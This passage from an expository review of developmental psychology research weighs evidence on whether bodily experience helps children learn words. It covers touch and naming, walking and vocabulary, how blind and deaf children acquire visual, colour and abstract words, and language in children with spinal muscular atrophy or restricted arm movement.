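To separate the effect of touch from that of interest, researchers have to choose which object the child touches. Seidl, Indarjit and Borovsky (2023), in *Touch to learn*, did this with 30 children aged 24 to 30 months. Each child saw the rubber bulb of a turkey baster and the cover of a paint roller for 10 to 12 seconds each. The child could touch one, while a glass lid covered the other, and the researchers varied which object was covered. The children heard the objects' made-up names, "toma" and "geeney", only afterwards, when they saw both objects on a screen. Nobody was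 holding an object by then, so touch could not have helped by giving the child a clearer view of it during naming.

The children seemed to recognise the name of the touched object slightly better, but the evidence is weak. The difference was small and could easily be chance in a simple comparison (a standardised effect of 0.24, p = 0.19), but it was reliable in a statistical model that allowed for differences between children and between objects. Touching an object may also have made it more interesting than one behind glass, so even this design does not fully rule out interest as the explanation.

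### Are words for things children can handle learned earlier?

If handling helps, children should generally learn names sooner for things they can handle. Psychologists measure this with body-object interaction ratings, in which adults judge how easily a person can physically interact with what a word names. In the ratings used in *What's on the Inside Counts*, a study of how children acquire concepts, "doll" scored 6.43 and "first" scored 1.27.

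Ratings made with adults in mind may misjudge a child's experience, so Emiko Muraki and colleagues published separate ratings for children in 2022. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, which uses both kinds, gives "fire" as an example of the difference. People can physically interact with fire, but it gets a low rating for children because it is dangerous.

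Comparisons of such ratings with age of acquisition have to control for how often children hear each word, since parents probably talk a lot about dolls and cups. Seidl and colleagues did this for a related measure, the number of senses involved in adults' descriptions of a thing, which is higher for "apple" than for "sky". They used 5,450 CDI checklists to determine the age at which children typically say each of 359 nouns. They controlled for how often the words occur in speech to children and to adults, how concrete they are, and how many features of any kind people list for them. Each additional sense was associated with learning the word 0.62 months (about 19 days) earlier.

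The effect is modest. The ages at which children learned the nouns had a standard deviation of 3.8 months, and a noun experienced through four senses would be learned less than two months before a noun experienced through one. The measure also counts taste and smell, so it does not specifically measure handling. Young children may learn "apple" early because they like apples, and controlling for frequency or concreteness would not rule that out.

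A second experiment in the same paper has a similar problem. Thirty-one toddlers were much better at finding the right picture for familiar words linked to at least three senses than for words linked only to sight (a standardised effect of 0.90). But the pictures appeared in pairs, such as candy and a button. Toddlers who preferred looking at candy would do well when they heard "candy" and badly when they heard "button", even if they knew both words equally well.

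Most other work on body-object interaction concerns how quickly older children process words they already know. Inkster, Wellsby and colleagues (2016), in *Development of Embodied Word Meanings*, had 54 children aged six and seven say words aloud after hearing them. Parents' ratings of how easily children can interact with the thing each word names helped predict how quickly the children responded. An earlier study with adult-based ratings had found an effect only from the age of eight, which suggests that it matters whose experience the ratings describe. But there are few such studies, and *The role of body–object interaction in children's concept processing* describes their results as mixed. These studies also cannot establish when or how the children first learned the words.

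### Early verbs and parts of the body

Many early verbs name things children do themselves. In *Body parts and early-learned verbs* (2008), Josita Maouene, Shohei Hidaka and Linda Smith asked 50 adults to name the one body part that came to mind for each of 101 verbs that English-speaking children usually know before age three. The adults strongly associated many of the verbs with one body part, such as "kick" with the leg.

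Maouene, Sethuraman and colleagues (2011), in *The body region correlates of concrete and abstract verbs*, asked whether a verb's association with a body region helps to predict when children learn it. Verbs that adults associate strongly with a single region were among the first that children learned. This association may even predict early learning better than the verb's concreteness, which the researchers measured in three ways, including how easily people can picture the verb's meaning and how many objects go with it. They also examined how frequent the verbs were.

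The finding fits the idea that a child learns "kick" by connecting it with a leg movement, but other explanations also fit. An action by one part of the body is often brief and easy to see, so a child could pick it out while watching others. Parents may also talk about such actions just as the child performs them. In addition, the associations come from adults, not from children learning the verbs. It would help separate these explanations to teach children matched verbs for actions by one body part and by the whole body, some by doing and some by watching.

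### Walking and vocabulary

Infants usually start walking at about 12 months, when their vocabulary is also starting to grow. Walking frees their hands and lets them carry a toy across the room to a parent, so it might help them learn words in much the same way as handling objects does.

In *Infant language development is related to the acquisition of walking* (2014), Eric Walle and Joseph Campos followed 44 infants from 10 to 13.5 months, with parents reporting on their progress every two weeks. The infants understood and said more words once they began to walk, beyond the increase expected from age. In a second study, all the infants were 12.5 months old, and the 37 who walked had larger vocabularies than the 38 who still crawled.

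*Point, walk, talk* (2019), by Charlotte Moore, Elika Bergelson and colleagues, also followed 44 infants, from 6 to 18 months, but found a different result. Infants who pointed had larger vocabularies than those who did not, while walkers had no such advantage over crawlers once the researchers accounted for age. It is not clear why the results differ, but with samples this small, a modest link could easily appear in one study and not in another.

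General maturation is the simplest rival explanation. Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined data from many experiments and found that children get steadily faster and more accurate at recognising words from infancy to age five. Any skill that appears during this period will therefore tend to accompany a larger vocabulary. Comparing infants of the same age only partly solves this problem, because an infant who develops quickly in general may both walk and talk early.

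Walking may also change what parents say. Lana Karasik, Catherine Tamis-LeMonda and Karen Adolph observed 50 mothers at home with their 13-month-olds for *Crawling and walking infants elicit different verbal responses from mothers* (2014). Walkers were more likely than crawlers to carry things over to their mothers, who tended to answer by suggesting something to do, such as "open it". In the study by Walle and Campos, features of the interaction between parent and child predicted vocabulary only among infants who could walk. This explanation competes with the idea that walking itself teaches the child something about words, but it still gives the body a role in learning, since walking would lead parents to say more useful things.

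A change in posture does not always have this kind of effect. The researchers who recorded how often infants touched named objects expected infants to attend to those objects more while sitting, because sitting frees the hands, but they found no difference between sitting and other positions. Children whose motor impairments delay or prevent walking provide a stronger test, which a later section discusses.

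### Does handling become part of the meaning?

Most of these findings concern how a child works out which thing a word refers to. A hand can help by directing attention to an object without contributing anything to the concept. The findings support the facilitation claim, but they do not show whether the feel of a cup or the movement of lifting it later becomes part of what the child understands by "cup".

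To get closer to the constitution claim, researchers need to show that a child's action changes what the child takes a word to mean. Wellsby and Pexman's review describes behavioural experiments of this kind. In one, an experimenter showed two-year-olds an object called a "wug" and moved it either up and down or from side to side. Some of the children then moved it the same way. When they had to choose another wug from two new objects, those who had moved the first one sideways chose the object that was stretched sideways, and those who had moved it up and down chose the tall one. Children who had only watched showed no such preference. According to Wellsby and Pexman, the researchers explained this by suggesting that the movement had become part of the child's concept and that the child re-enacted it when judging the new objects.

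The experiment shows more than the head-camera studies do, because all the children knew which object was the wug and had seen it move. Their own action affected which other things they thought the word covered. But this could happen without the children re-enacting the movement. Moving an object sideways may lead a child to notice its width, and the child could then simply remember that wugs are wide. A stronger test would teach children the word in the same way and later have them choose a wug while making a different arm movement. If the preference disappeared, the original movement would still be contributing to their choice.

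The position of the body can also affect word learning. In another experiment that Wellsby and Pexman describe, toddlers aged 18 to 24 months saw one object on their left and another on their right. The experimenter took both away and said a new name while indicating one of the empty places. Most of the toddlers later gave the name to the object that had been there, but they did worse if they had changed from sitting to standing in between. Samuelson, Smith and colleagues (2011) argue in *Grounding Word Learning in Space* that children use a shared location to bind a name to an object. But being on the left doesn't seem to be part of the new word's meaning, and a child who knows the word well can presumably use it in any posture.

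## How do children born blind or deaf learn words for what they cannot perceive?

A sighted toddler may hold a toy so close that it hides everything else in the room. A child born blind has no such view and cannot see where a parent is looking or pointing. If learning a word required seeing what it refers to, blind children would struggle with words in general and never learn what "see" or "blue" means.

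Philosophers such as John Locke held that people never develop a concept, or a word for it, without the right sensory input, according to the psychologist Barbara Landau in the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*. Some twentieth-century psychologists called blind people's use of visual words "verbalism". One of these psychologists, Cutsforth, thought verbalism cut blind children's thinking off from their experience and seriously impaired their development, according to Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues (2012) in *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*.

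### What does a blind child mean by "look"?

Landau and fellow psychologist Lila Gleitman followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years and described them in their book *Language and Experience* (1985). The children said "look" and "see" from about 30 months, as early and as often as sighted children. To find out what the children meant by these words, Landau and Gleitman tested one of them, a girl usually called Kelli, at age three, along with four blindfolded sighted children of the same age (*The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, 1984).

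When someone told Kelli to touch a table, she tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, she kept her head still and ran her hands all over its surfaces. She could also touch the table without "looking" at it, by banging it, and then explore it once she was allowed to look. The sighted children turned their covered eyes towards the table, even when told to look with their hands. Landau and Gleitman concluded that all the children took "look" to mean exploring something with one's main sense for learning about objects. Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the experiment with a totally blind three-year-old boy, who also used his hands.

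Kelli's "look" seems to rest on what she did with her hands, which fits an embodied theory well. But she also understood how other people see. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show her mother the back of her trousers, and hid an object by putting her own body between it and her mother. Touch does not work at a distance, so Kelli cannot have thought that her mother's seeing was the same as touching.

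Kelli understood "see" without ever having seen anything. If the relevant experience is seeing, this refutes the necessity claim for that word. A defender can reply that Kelli had other relevant experience, since she had often noticed what her mother could and could not tell from across a room. That is plausible, but it makes the claim much weaker, because the required experience would then be of how another person behaves rather than of seeing.

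It is also unclear how Kelli learned the words. In 15 hours of video, her mother mostly said "look" and "see" when an object was in or near Kelli's hand, but this was true of almost every common verb she used, so Kelli could not have told "look" from "play" or "put" by the situation alone. Landau and Gleitman argued that the sentences around the verbs gave her the information she still needed, an idea discussed in a later section.

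### How far behind are blind children?

Most early studies of blind children's vocabulary had fewer than ten participants, and their results conflicted on whether blind children start talking late. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (*The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, 2024) collected CDI vocabulary checklists for 40 blind children aged 7 to 57 months, who had at most minimal light perception and no other diagnosed disability. They compared them with checklists for 6,574 sighted children from Wordbank.

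The researchers measured each blind child's vocabulary delay in months. They found the age at which a typical sighted child (one at the 50th percentile) says as many words as the blind child, and subtracted it from the blind child's age. For example, a blind 30-month-old who says 300 words matches a typical sighted 25-month-old, so the delay is 5 months.

The average delay was 7.2 months, but the children ranged from 11 months ahead to 44.5 months behind, so the average is a poor guide to any one blind child's progress. About 19% were ahead of the typical sighted child, whereas about half would have been if blindness made no difference. Older children had longer delays, by about two weeks for each extra month of age, partly because a one-year-old cannot be 18 months behind. Blind adults generally do as well as sighted adults on language tasks, so most of these children presumably catch up,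 though nobody has established when.

These results support the facilitation claim, but they do not show how sight helps. Blind infants start reaching for objects they hear at about 8 to 12 months, much later than sighted infants start reaching for objects they see. They may also point less, and parents cannot use their gaze to tell what interests them. Any of these could slow word learning.

The kinds of words blind children say are much less unusual. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson matched 37 of the children with sighted children who said the same number of words. They found no reliable difference in the words' length, part of speech, topic or concreteness, in the main sense used to perceive what the words name, or in how easily a child can interact with it. The average concreteness rating was 4.14 for the blind children's words and 4.08 for the sighted children's. Small differences may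 still exist. Three of the six comparisons had p-values between 0.03 and 0.06, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers used a stricter threshold because they made six comparisons.

Most of the words in both groups were classed as "visual" using the Lancaster norms, which are based on ratings by sighted adults. These adults rate "playground" as mainly visual, although a blind child can hear a playground and climb on it. But when the researchers considered how exclusively each word relates to sight, they found that blind children were less likely to say words such as "light", which no other sense captures well, than visual words such as "table".

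### Words for colour and looking

Erin Campbell and Elika Bergelson's group then examined such words directly in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025). They matched each of 36 blind children with two sighted children who said the same number of words. The blind children were older, at 32 months on average against 24, because of their vocabulary delay. The group chose 30 words from the CDI. Ten were visual ("look", "see", "dark" and seven colours), ten were auditory (such as "moo", "loud" and "listen") and ten were abstract (such as "good", "wait", "pretend" and "tomorrow"). Their statistical model predicted whether a child said each word, allowing for the child's age and for the word's frequency, its length and how much it sounds like what it means.

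Blind children were at a particular disadvantage with the visual words. The researchers report that sighted children were 7.08 times more likely to say them, a figure that is easy to misread. The model works with odds, which are the probability that a child says a word divided by the probability that the child does not. It estimates the gap between the blind and sighted children for auditory words, and then how much wider the gap is for visual words. The extra gap is 1.96 on a logarithmic scale, and e to the power 1.96 is about 7.1. The reported figure is therefore a ratio of two odds ratios:

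7.08 ≈ (sighted odds ÷ blind odds, for visual words) ÷ (sighted odds ÷ blind odds, for auditory words)

Suppose a blind child and a sighted child are equally likely to say "moo". If the sighted child has a 50% chance of saying "blue", or odds of 1 to 1, the blind child's odds are 1 to 7.08, or a chance of about 12%. If the sighted child's chance is 95%, the blind child's is about 73%. The sighted child does not say seven times as many visual words in either case.

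The blind children had no such extra disadvantage with abstract words, so they were not simply worse at everything they could not touch or hear. However, seven of the ten visual words were colours, so the result is mostly about colour. The model also did not account for unmeasured differences in difficulty between words, because the version that did so failed to run properly. This makes it less certain that the result extends to other visual words, although a longer list of 16 visual, 8 auditory and 13 abstract words gave the same pattern.

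Parents' reports are another possible source of error. A parent may assume that a blind child cannot be saying "blue", or may be more likely to notice the word because it is surprising. For overall vocabulary, the checklists agree with other measures about as well for blind children as for sighted children, but that does not establish how accurate they are for these few words. Still, some blind children said colour words as early as 16 months. Campbell, Davis and colleagues suggest that many others may start saying such words later because other words are more useful to them.

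This result is compatible with the earlier finding that blind and sighted children say similar kinds of words. The longer CDI form has 680 words, so a child can say none of the ten purely visual ones without much effect on the averages. The earlier comparison also counted both "blue" and "table" as visual words, so a blind child who says "table" but not "blue" would look much like a sighted child.

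### Deaf children and late access to language

Blind children hear language from birth, but most deaf children have hearing parents and may at first have little access to any language. Campbell, Davis and colleagues therefore also studied deaf children to find out whether late access to language makes abstract words especially hard to learn, as it might if children learn such words mainly through other words.

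They first compared 20 deaf children who were learning spoken English with 40 hearing children who said equally many words. The deaf children had received cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve, at between 8 and 35 months. Once the model adjusted for age, they were less likely to say words of each of the three kinds, largely because they were about 11 months older than the hearing children with equal vocabularies. Their disadvantage was greater for abstract words than for visual words, by a factor of 2.43 (again a ratio of odds ratios). It was not reliably greater for auditory words than for visual words, perhaps because the implants gave them access to sound.

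The second comparison was between two groups of deaf children learning American Sign Language (ASL). Seventy-two had learned it from birth from a deaf parent. The other 36 had hearing parents and had started learning it between 6 and 42 months of age. Both groups were less likely to produce abstract signs than visual ones, but the late learners had no extra difficulty with abstract signs.

Both groups also produced fewer auditory signs than visual ones, but this is not good evidence that deafness makes auditory signs hard to learn. All the children were deaf, so we can't tell whether hearing children learning ASL would have produced more of them. There were only six auditory signs, including "radio" and "hearing aid", which are probably hard for other reasons, and some deaf children signed "hear" at 18 months.

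The researchers pooled the children into two groups, 112 with early access to language and 56 with late access, and compared only visual and abstract words. Children with late access were less likely to produce words of either kind, but the gap was no larger for abstract words than for visual ones.

It is therefore doubtful that late access harms the learning of abstract words in particular. The extra deficit appeared only in the smallest group, its p-value (0.034) was not far below the usual threshold, and the researchers had not preregistered their analyses. The deficit could still be real for children with implants, who hear less clearly as well as later, and pooling them with signers might hide it. Campbell, Davis and colleagues add that children with late access may have produced too few abstract words for a difference to show. The abstract words were also easy ones, such as "wait",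 which a child can learn a good deal about by being made to wait. The results are therefore not much help in predicting how a child with late access will learn a word like "justice".

### Do parents talk differently to blind children?

Blind children might say "blue" less because they hear it less. To find out, Campbell, Righter and colleagues recorded 15 blind children aged 6 to 30 months at home for *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children* (2025). Each child wore an audio recorder for up to 16 hours. The researchers compared these recordings with those of 15 sighted children of similar age and family background, and transcribed 40 minutes for each child in both groups.

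The blind and sighted children heard almost the same amount of speech, about 2,120 adult words an hour by an automatic count. Purely visual words made up 10% of the words blind children heard and 11% of those sighted children heard. The only reliable difference was that people around blind children talked slightly more about past, future or hypothetical events. Verbs describing such events appeared in 34% of the utterances blind children heard and 29% of those sighted children heard, although the software that classified the verbs agreed with human judges only 76% of the time.

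This makes it unlikely that blind children say few colour words because they rarely hear them. But with 15 children in each group, the researchers could rule out only large differences. Counting words also doesn't show how parents use them. "Look at the blue one" helps a sighted child choose between two cups, but a blind child may learn only that "blue" can describe a cup.

### How much do blind and deaf adults know?

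People born blind have very detailed knowledge of visual words by adulthood. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 adults born blind and 22 sighted adults to rate how similar verbs are in meaning. Each person judged 2,041 pairs, such as "peek" and "stare", which took six to eight hours. The researchers compared both groups with a separate group of sighted people.

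The blind group's average ratings matched those of the separate sighted group about as closely as the first sighted group's did. For verbs of seeing, the correlations were 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the first sighted group. For verbs of giving off light, they were 0.93 and 0.91. Blind people distinguished a brief glance from a long stare, a bright blaze from a faint glow, and a steady glow from an unsteady twinkle. They also distinguished verbs of seeing from verbs of touching. Kelli had used her hands when told to look, but these blind adults treated "look" as something done with the eyes when nobody said who was looking.

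One objection is that the participants knew only which words tend to occur together, not what the words mean. Bedny and colleagues replied that blind people also define such words well. A blind woman in Landau and Gleitman's research explained "notice" by saying that someone could sit in a rocking chair without noticing its colour. This is good evidence of understanding, because she applied the word to a new case and got the visual detail right. But many of Bedny's blind participants had a master's degree, so they may know more than most blind adults.

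Blind people do not seem to treat visual words simply as abstract ones. Campbell, Davis and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues in which blind adults' brains responded differently to words for things they cannot perceive, such as "rainbow", than to abstract words such as "freedom". Their responses to "rainbow" also differed from those to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

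Deaf adults likewise know a good deal about sound. In a study by Karen Emmorey and colleagues, deaf signers felt sounds as vibrations and described 95% of them in ASL, often by naming the source or showing its movement with their hands.

### Can the other senses make up for the missing one?

A defender of embodiment can reply that blind people ground these words in the body through other senses. A blind child can learn the shape of a cup by hand, and Kelli could look at a table by feeling it. This is true of many words that sighted adults call visual. In the study by Chauvey and colleagues, ten congenitally blind adults made about as many visual references as ten sighted adults when describing their parents, but more references to sound.

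Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, found something similar for touch. They asked 17 sighted Dutch speakers and 17 who had been blind from birth or early childhood how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind participants gave higher ratings for touch on average (3.35 against 2.74), except for animals, few of which they are likely to have handled. Their ratings for sight were about the same as those of the sighted participants (4.09 and 4.36). Because the question was about "people" and not "you", these ratings reflect what the blind participants knew about how much other people rely on sight, rather than visual experiences of their own.

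Ratings cannot show whether touch contributes to a blind person's understanding of a word. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) discusses studying congenitally blind people as a way to test cause and effect, and Bottini has since combined this approach with interference from hand posture. In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025), 25 early-blind and 25 sighted adults memorised phrases with their hands either on the table or behind their back. Earlier work had shown that people are worse at remembering phrases such as "to take a cup" when they hold their hands behind their back. If blind people understand "to see a cup" partly by simulating hand movements, that posture should make them worse at remembering this phrase too.

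The posture improved blind participants' memory for phrases about seeing, rather than impairing it, and had no reliable effect on sighted participants. Dutriaux and Bottini suggest that simulated hand movements make verbs such as "see" and "admire" feel alike to blind people, so suppressing the movements makes the verbs easier to tell apart. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Although the difference between the groups is interesting, the experiment is weak support for simulation if simulation can explain both better and worse memory.

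Colour is a better test of the reply, because only sight can detect it. A blind person can feel that a tomato is round but not that it is red. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* opens with an old thought experiment in which a blind child gets to know a whole city through the other senses, but knows colours only from what people explain. If learning a word required perceiving what it describes through at least one sense, people born blind should know nothing about colours.

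Blind people know a lot about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that they can reason about what causes things to have their colours. Chauvey and colleagues describe an experiment by Susanna Millar in which children aged 8 to 13 judged whether pairs such as "snow" and "black" go together. Other pairs covered touch, sound and space. Blind children made errors on 4% of the pairs and sighted children on 2%, and from the age of ten the blind children did as well as the sighted ones.

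Their knowledge of colour is less uniform, however. Some blind adults arrange colours in the usual circle, while others arrange them in their own ways. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree most about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of artefacts whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs. Someone can usually explain the reason for such colours, which may be why they are easier to learn without seeing them.

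Language must supply much of this knowledge, but researchers disagree about how. Campbell, Davis and colleagues cite studies in which the contexts of colour words predict blind people's associations, such as red with heat and blue with cold. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and others argue that blind people instead draw inferences from what they hear. A person who knows that an animal lives on snow and hides from predators might infer that it is white without being told. In *Seeing Through Language*, Savic objects that this is circular as an account of early learning, because a child needs to know many words before making such inferences. The objection is strong for a toddler learning their first colour words, but much weaker for an adult who already knows what snow and predators are.

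Colour words are therefore evidence against the claim that learning a word's meaning requires a particular sense, but they do not show that a person could learn "red" with no bodily experience at all. A blind child has felt heat and tasted tomatoes, and may ground "red" indirectly through words for such things.

They also make the constitution claim harder to defend in its simplest form. Dutriaux and Bottini describe two brain-imaging studies in which activity in an area for seeing colour reflected how similar colours are, but only in sighted people. In blind people, activity in areas associated with abstract knowledge did so instead. If both groups understand "red", re-enacting the sight of red cannot be a necessary part of understanding the word. A defender can still say that the two groups have somewhat different concepts, and there is some evidence for this. In an experiment by Andrew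 Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but, unlike sighted participants, did not use colour to sort them into groups.

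## Do children who cannot move normally learn action words differently?

Embodied theories give action as large a role as perception. The most direct way to test the role of action is to study children who have never been able to perform actions such as grasping and walking. These children hear the verbs and see other people perform the actions every day, so they mainly lack the experience of doing them. Typical toddlers cannot provide this test because they have been grasping things for months before they say their first word.

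Suppose a girl has never grasped anything or taken a step. If the facilitation claim is true, she should learn "grasp" and "walk" late. If the necessity claim is true and the experience required is her own movement, she should never learn them. If the constitution claim is true, her understanding of these words, but not of "cloud", should lack something. If she is equally slow to learn "cloud", her difficulty probably has another cause, such as long hospital stays or a brain injury.

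### Understanding without speech or movement

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Type 1 begins before six months of age, and untreated children never sit unsupported. The disease also weakens the muscles used for breathing and speaking, so a child's speech is a poor measure of what the child understands.

Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, used tests that required neither speech nor hand movements. They reviewed the results of 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11 at a clinic in Milan. An examiner pointed to each possible answer in turn, and the child signalled "yes" or "no" in any reliable way, such as by moving an eyebrow. On a test of completing visual patterns, the median score corresponded to an IQ of 120. Thirteen children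 also took a test in which they heard a sentence and chose the matching picture from four. Their median score was at the 50th percentile for Italian children of their age. Children who could move more also tended to speak better (a correlation of 0.83), but they did not understand sentences reliably better (−0.37, p = 0.22).

These children had learned a normal amount of grammar with very little experience of handling objects and none of walking. This is good evidence that language in general does not depend on such experience. It is weaker evidence about action words, because the sentence test measured how well the children understood constructions such as passives and negatives. A child could do well on it without knowing exactly how pushing differs from pulling.

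The sample also favoured more able children. Zappa and colleagues included only those in stable health who had a clear way of signalling "yes" and "no", and five children did not finish the sentence test because they were tired or inattentive. The study had no control group. An examiner who knows the answer may also unintentionally pause at the right picture. A study that avoided this problem by tracking children's eyes had a less favourable result. In it, 12 untreated children with type 1 were slower and less accurate than healthy children at matching pairs of items such as objects, letters and numbers (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*).

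Most of the evidence on single words comes from parents' reports. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* (Laudańska, van der Venne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian study of children with SMA type 1. Comprehension was normal in 81% of the children, but more than 80% were below the 5th percentile for the number of words they said. Parents may overestimate how much a silent child understands, but the gap between comprehension and speech is large. *Toddling into language* (Woll and Sieratzki, 2002) likewise reports that toddlers with SMA made normal progress in vocabulary and had grammar ahead of their age.

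### Why do some children with SMA have language delays?

Drugs that became available from 2016 allow many more children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy to survive, and some of them learn to sit. Treated children's language is still often delayed. Brusa, Buchignani and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive language and social communication abilities in children with spinal muscular atrophy*, asked the parents of 15 treated children, aged two to six, which of 396 words their child said. Thirteen children could say at least some of the words. The median was 4 words among the seven children whose symptoms had begun by three months of age, and 298 among the eight whose symptoms had begun later. Some children in the second group were much older, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The two groups had similar movement scores when last tested.

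In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) found more support for embodiment in the test results of 32 treated children with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months. The median language score was 80, compared with a general population average of 100, and both comprehension and speech were below average. Children who used their hands more skilfully tended to have better language (a correlation of 0.75). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for gross motor function, which includes control of the head, trunk and limbs.

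This is what we would expect if handling objects helps children learn words. But children with skilful hands also had higher cognitive scores, and the researchers did not adjust for those scores when they examined language. Their published correlations imply that adjusting would reduce the link between hand skill and language from 0.75 to about 0.53. Even 0.53 may overstate how much handling helps learning, since a child with weak hands may understand a request on a language test but be unable to carry it out.

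SMA may also affect the brain directly. The protein that people with SMA lack is normally found throughout the body, and Gómez-Andrés, Farrar and colleagues (2026), in *285th ENMC international workshop*, suggest that a shortage of it before birth and in early life may disturb brain development. Their best evidence comes from children treated before they had symptoms. Some of these children move almost normally but still start talking late or stutter, which a lack of movement cannot easily explain. In a German study of 40 children identified through newborn screening, most of them before symptoms appeared, 12 of the 33 tested for comprehension scored below average.

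Gnazzo and colleagues add two other possible causes. Many tests require children to speak, point or work quickly, so they underestimate children with weak muscles. Children with SMA also spend more time in hospital and less time exploring or playing with others. A delay in a child with SMA is therefore weak evidence that movement helps word learning. Normal comprehension is easier to interpret, because the child achieved it despite these disadvantages.

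### Children with restricted arms

Conditions that mainly affect the arms allow a more precise test, because the same child can perform some actions and not others. In obstetric brachial plexus palsy, a difficult delivery damages the nerves that control one arm. In arthrogryposis, the joints are stiff and the muscles weak from before birth, often in both arms. If learning an action word depends on the child's own experience of the action, a child with restricted arms but healthy legs should have trouble with "grasp" but not with "kick".

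In *Verbal fluency and semantic association deficits in children*, Koriakina, Agranovich and colleagues (2025) compared 36 children who had one of these conditions with 32 healthy children, all aged 7 to 15. In some tasks, the children had a minute to name as many actions, animals, occupations, musical instruments or words beginning with T as they could. In others, they named pictures of objects and actions, or chose which of four pictures went with a fifth.

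The children with restricted arm movement named fewer actions than the healthy children, but they also named fewer animals, occupations and words beginning with T. They did worse at naming pictures of both objects and actions, and at matching objects with actions and with other objects. Koriakina and colleagues do not report a difference for musical instruments, although people play nearly all of them with their hands.

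The constitution claim does not predict this pattern. Experience of grasping has no obvious bearing on how many words beginning with T a child can think of in a minute. Such tasks depend heavily on memory, attention and speed. Koriakina and colleagues acknowledge that the children may also have missed a lot of school because of operations and rehabilitation. The two groups were similar in age, but the researchers report no IQ scores and did not account for time spent in hospital or at school.

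One result fits the embodied account better. Thirteen children with more than one affected limb were worse at matching actions with objects than ten children with only one affected hand. But the groups differed only on this task, and the researchers lacked information about the affected limbs of some children. Children with more affected limbs may also need more treatment and so miss more school.

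Several of the same researchers interpret the results differently in a later review, *Embodied language and early motor restriction* (Kadieva, Blagoveshchensky and colleagues, 2026). They say that the deficits were greatest for action and occupation words and that general vocabulary and grammar were normal. But the 2025 study describes no test of grammar or general vocabulary, and its results for animals and objects are evidence against a deficit confined to action words.

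Kadieva and colleagues offer three explanations for those broader deficits. Children may partly understand animals through movement, for instance by knowing that they run or that one can pet them. Children who handle fewer objects may also hear their parents name fewer of them at the right moment. Or the deficits may result from time in hospital and less contact with other children. The first explanation would reconcile these deficits with the constitution claim, but if a poor score for animals counts as a deficit in action knowledge, it is hard to think of a result that would count against the claim. The second supports only facilitation, and the third has little to do with embodiment.

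Low general intelligence is probably not the cause. According to the review, children with these conditions did as well as healthy children on a test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns. But they were worse at remembering digits and pictures, and weaker memory could lower their scores on most of the language tasks.

### A brain response specific to hand verbs

The best evidence for a specific effect comes from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. When people hear the same sound repeatedly and then a different one, their brains respond automatically to the change, usually within 150 to 250 milliseconds. Bredikhin and colleagues (2023), whose study Kadieva and colleagues review, used this response to compare verbs for hand and leg actions. In children with restricted arms, the response to hand verbs was later and weaker than in healthy children. Their responses to leg verbs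 and to similar-sounding made-up words were normal.

Missed schooling or a poor memory would not easily produce this pattern. The pattern suggests that experience of moving the hands affects how the brain processes words for hand actions, as Pulvermüller's theory predicts. But it doesn't show that the children understood the verbs less well. If motor activity is only a by-product of understanding, as Mahon and Caramazza proposed, children who have rarely used their hands normally could lack it and still understand "grasp" perfectly. An untimed picture test could check whether they confuse "grasp" with "pinch", for example, without requiring them to speak or point.

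Other recordings suggest the effects on the brain are much broader. Kadieva and colleagues describe a study in which children watched videos of everyday activities. Brain activity was less similar from child to child among those with restricted arm movement than among healthy children. The difference was about the same whether a scene showed arm movements, leg movements, both or neither.

### Cerebral palsy

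Cerebral palsy is a much more familiar cause of movement problems in children, but it is a poor test of embodiment because the damage to the developing brain that causes it can also affect language directly. In one study that Laudańska and colleagues review, 36% of patients aged 2 to 18 showed no understanding of any communication. Another study followed children with cerebral palsy who could not speak. Most learned to understand new words more slowly than typical children, and those who knew more words at age four later learned faster. We can't tell from either result how much of the difficulty comes from moving less. A child with cerebral palsy who understands "grasp" without ever having grasped anything would still be evidence against the necessity claim, since brain damage would not have made the word easier to learn.

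### Learning "behind" without crawling or walking

Moving around might help children learn spatial words. An infant who crawls behind a sofa loses sight of the room, and may learn from this how "behind" differs from "in front of". Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014) write in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* that Dutch children who walked early used more spatial language at 32 months, partly because they had moved around more while exploring.

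Children with type 2 SMA provide a better test of whether such experience is necessary. Type 2 is milder than type 1, and most children with it learn to sit at the usual age, but they cannot crawl or walk. *Early locomotion and the development of spatial language* compared 12 French children with type 2, about 33 months old on average, with 12 healthy children of the same age. Those with SMA had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. They understood spatial terms as well as the healthy children and were better at producing them, especially the French words for "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

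With only 12 children in each group, the advantage in production may not be reliable. But even equal performance refutes the claim that children must move around by themselves to learn these words. The children may still have needed some experience of moving through space, which they got when their parents carried them or pushed them in a chair. They could also reach for things, which would help them learn where objects are in relation to each other.

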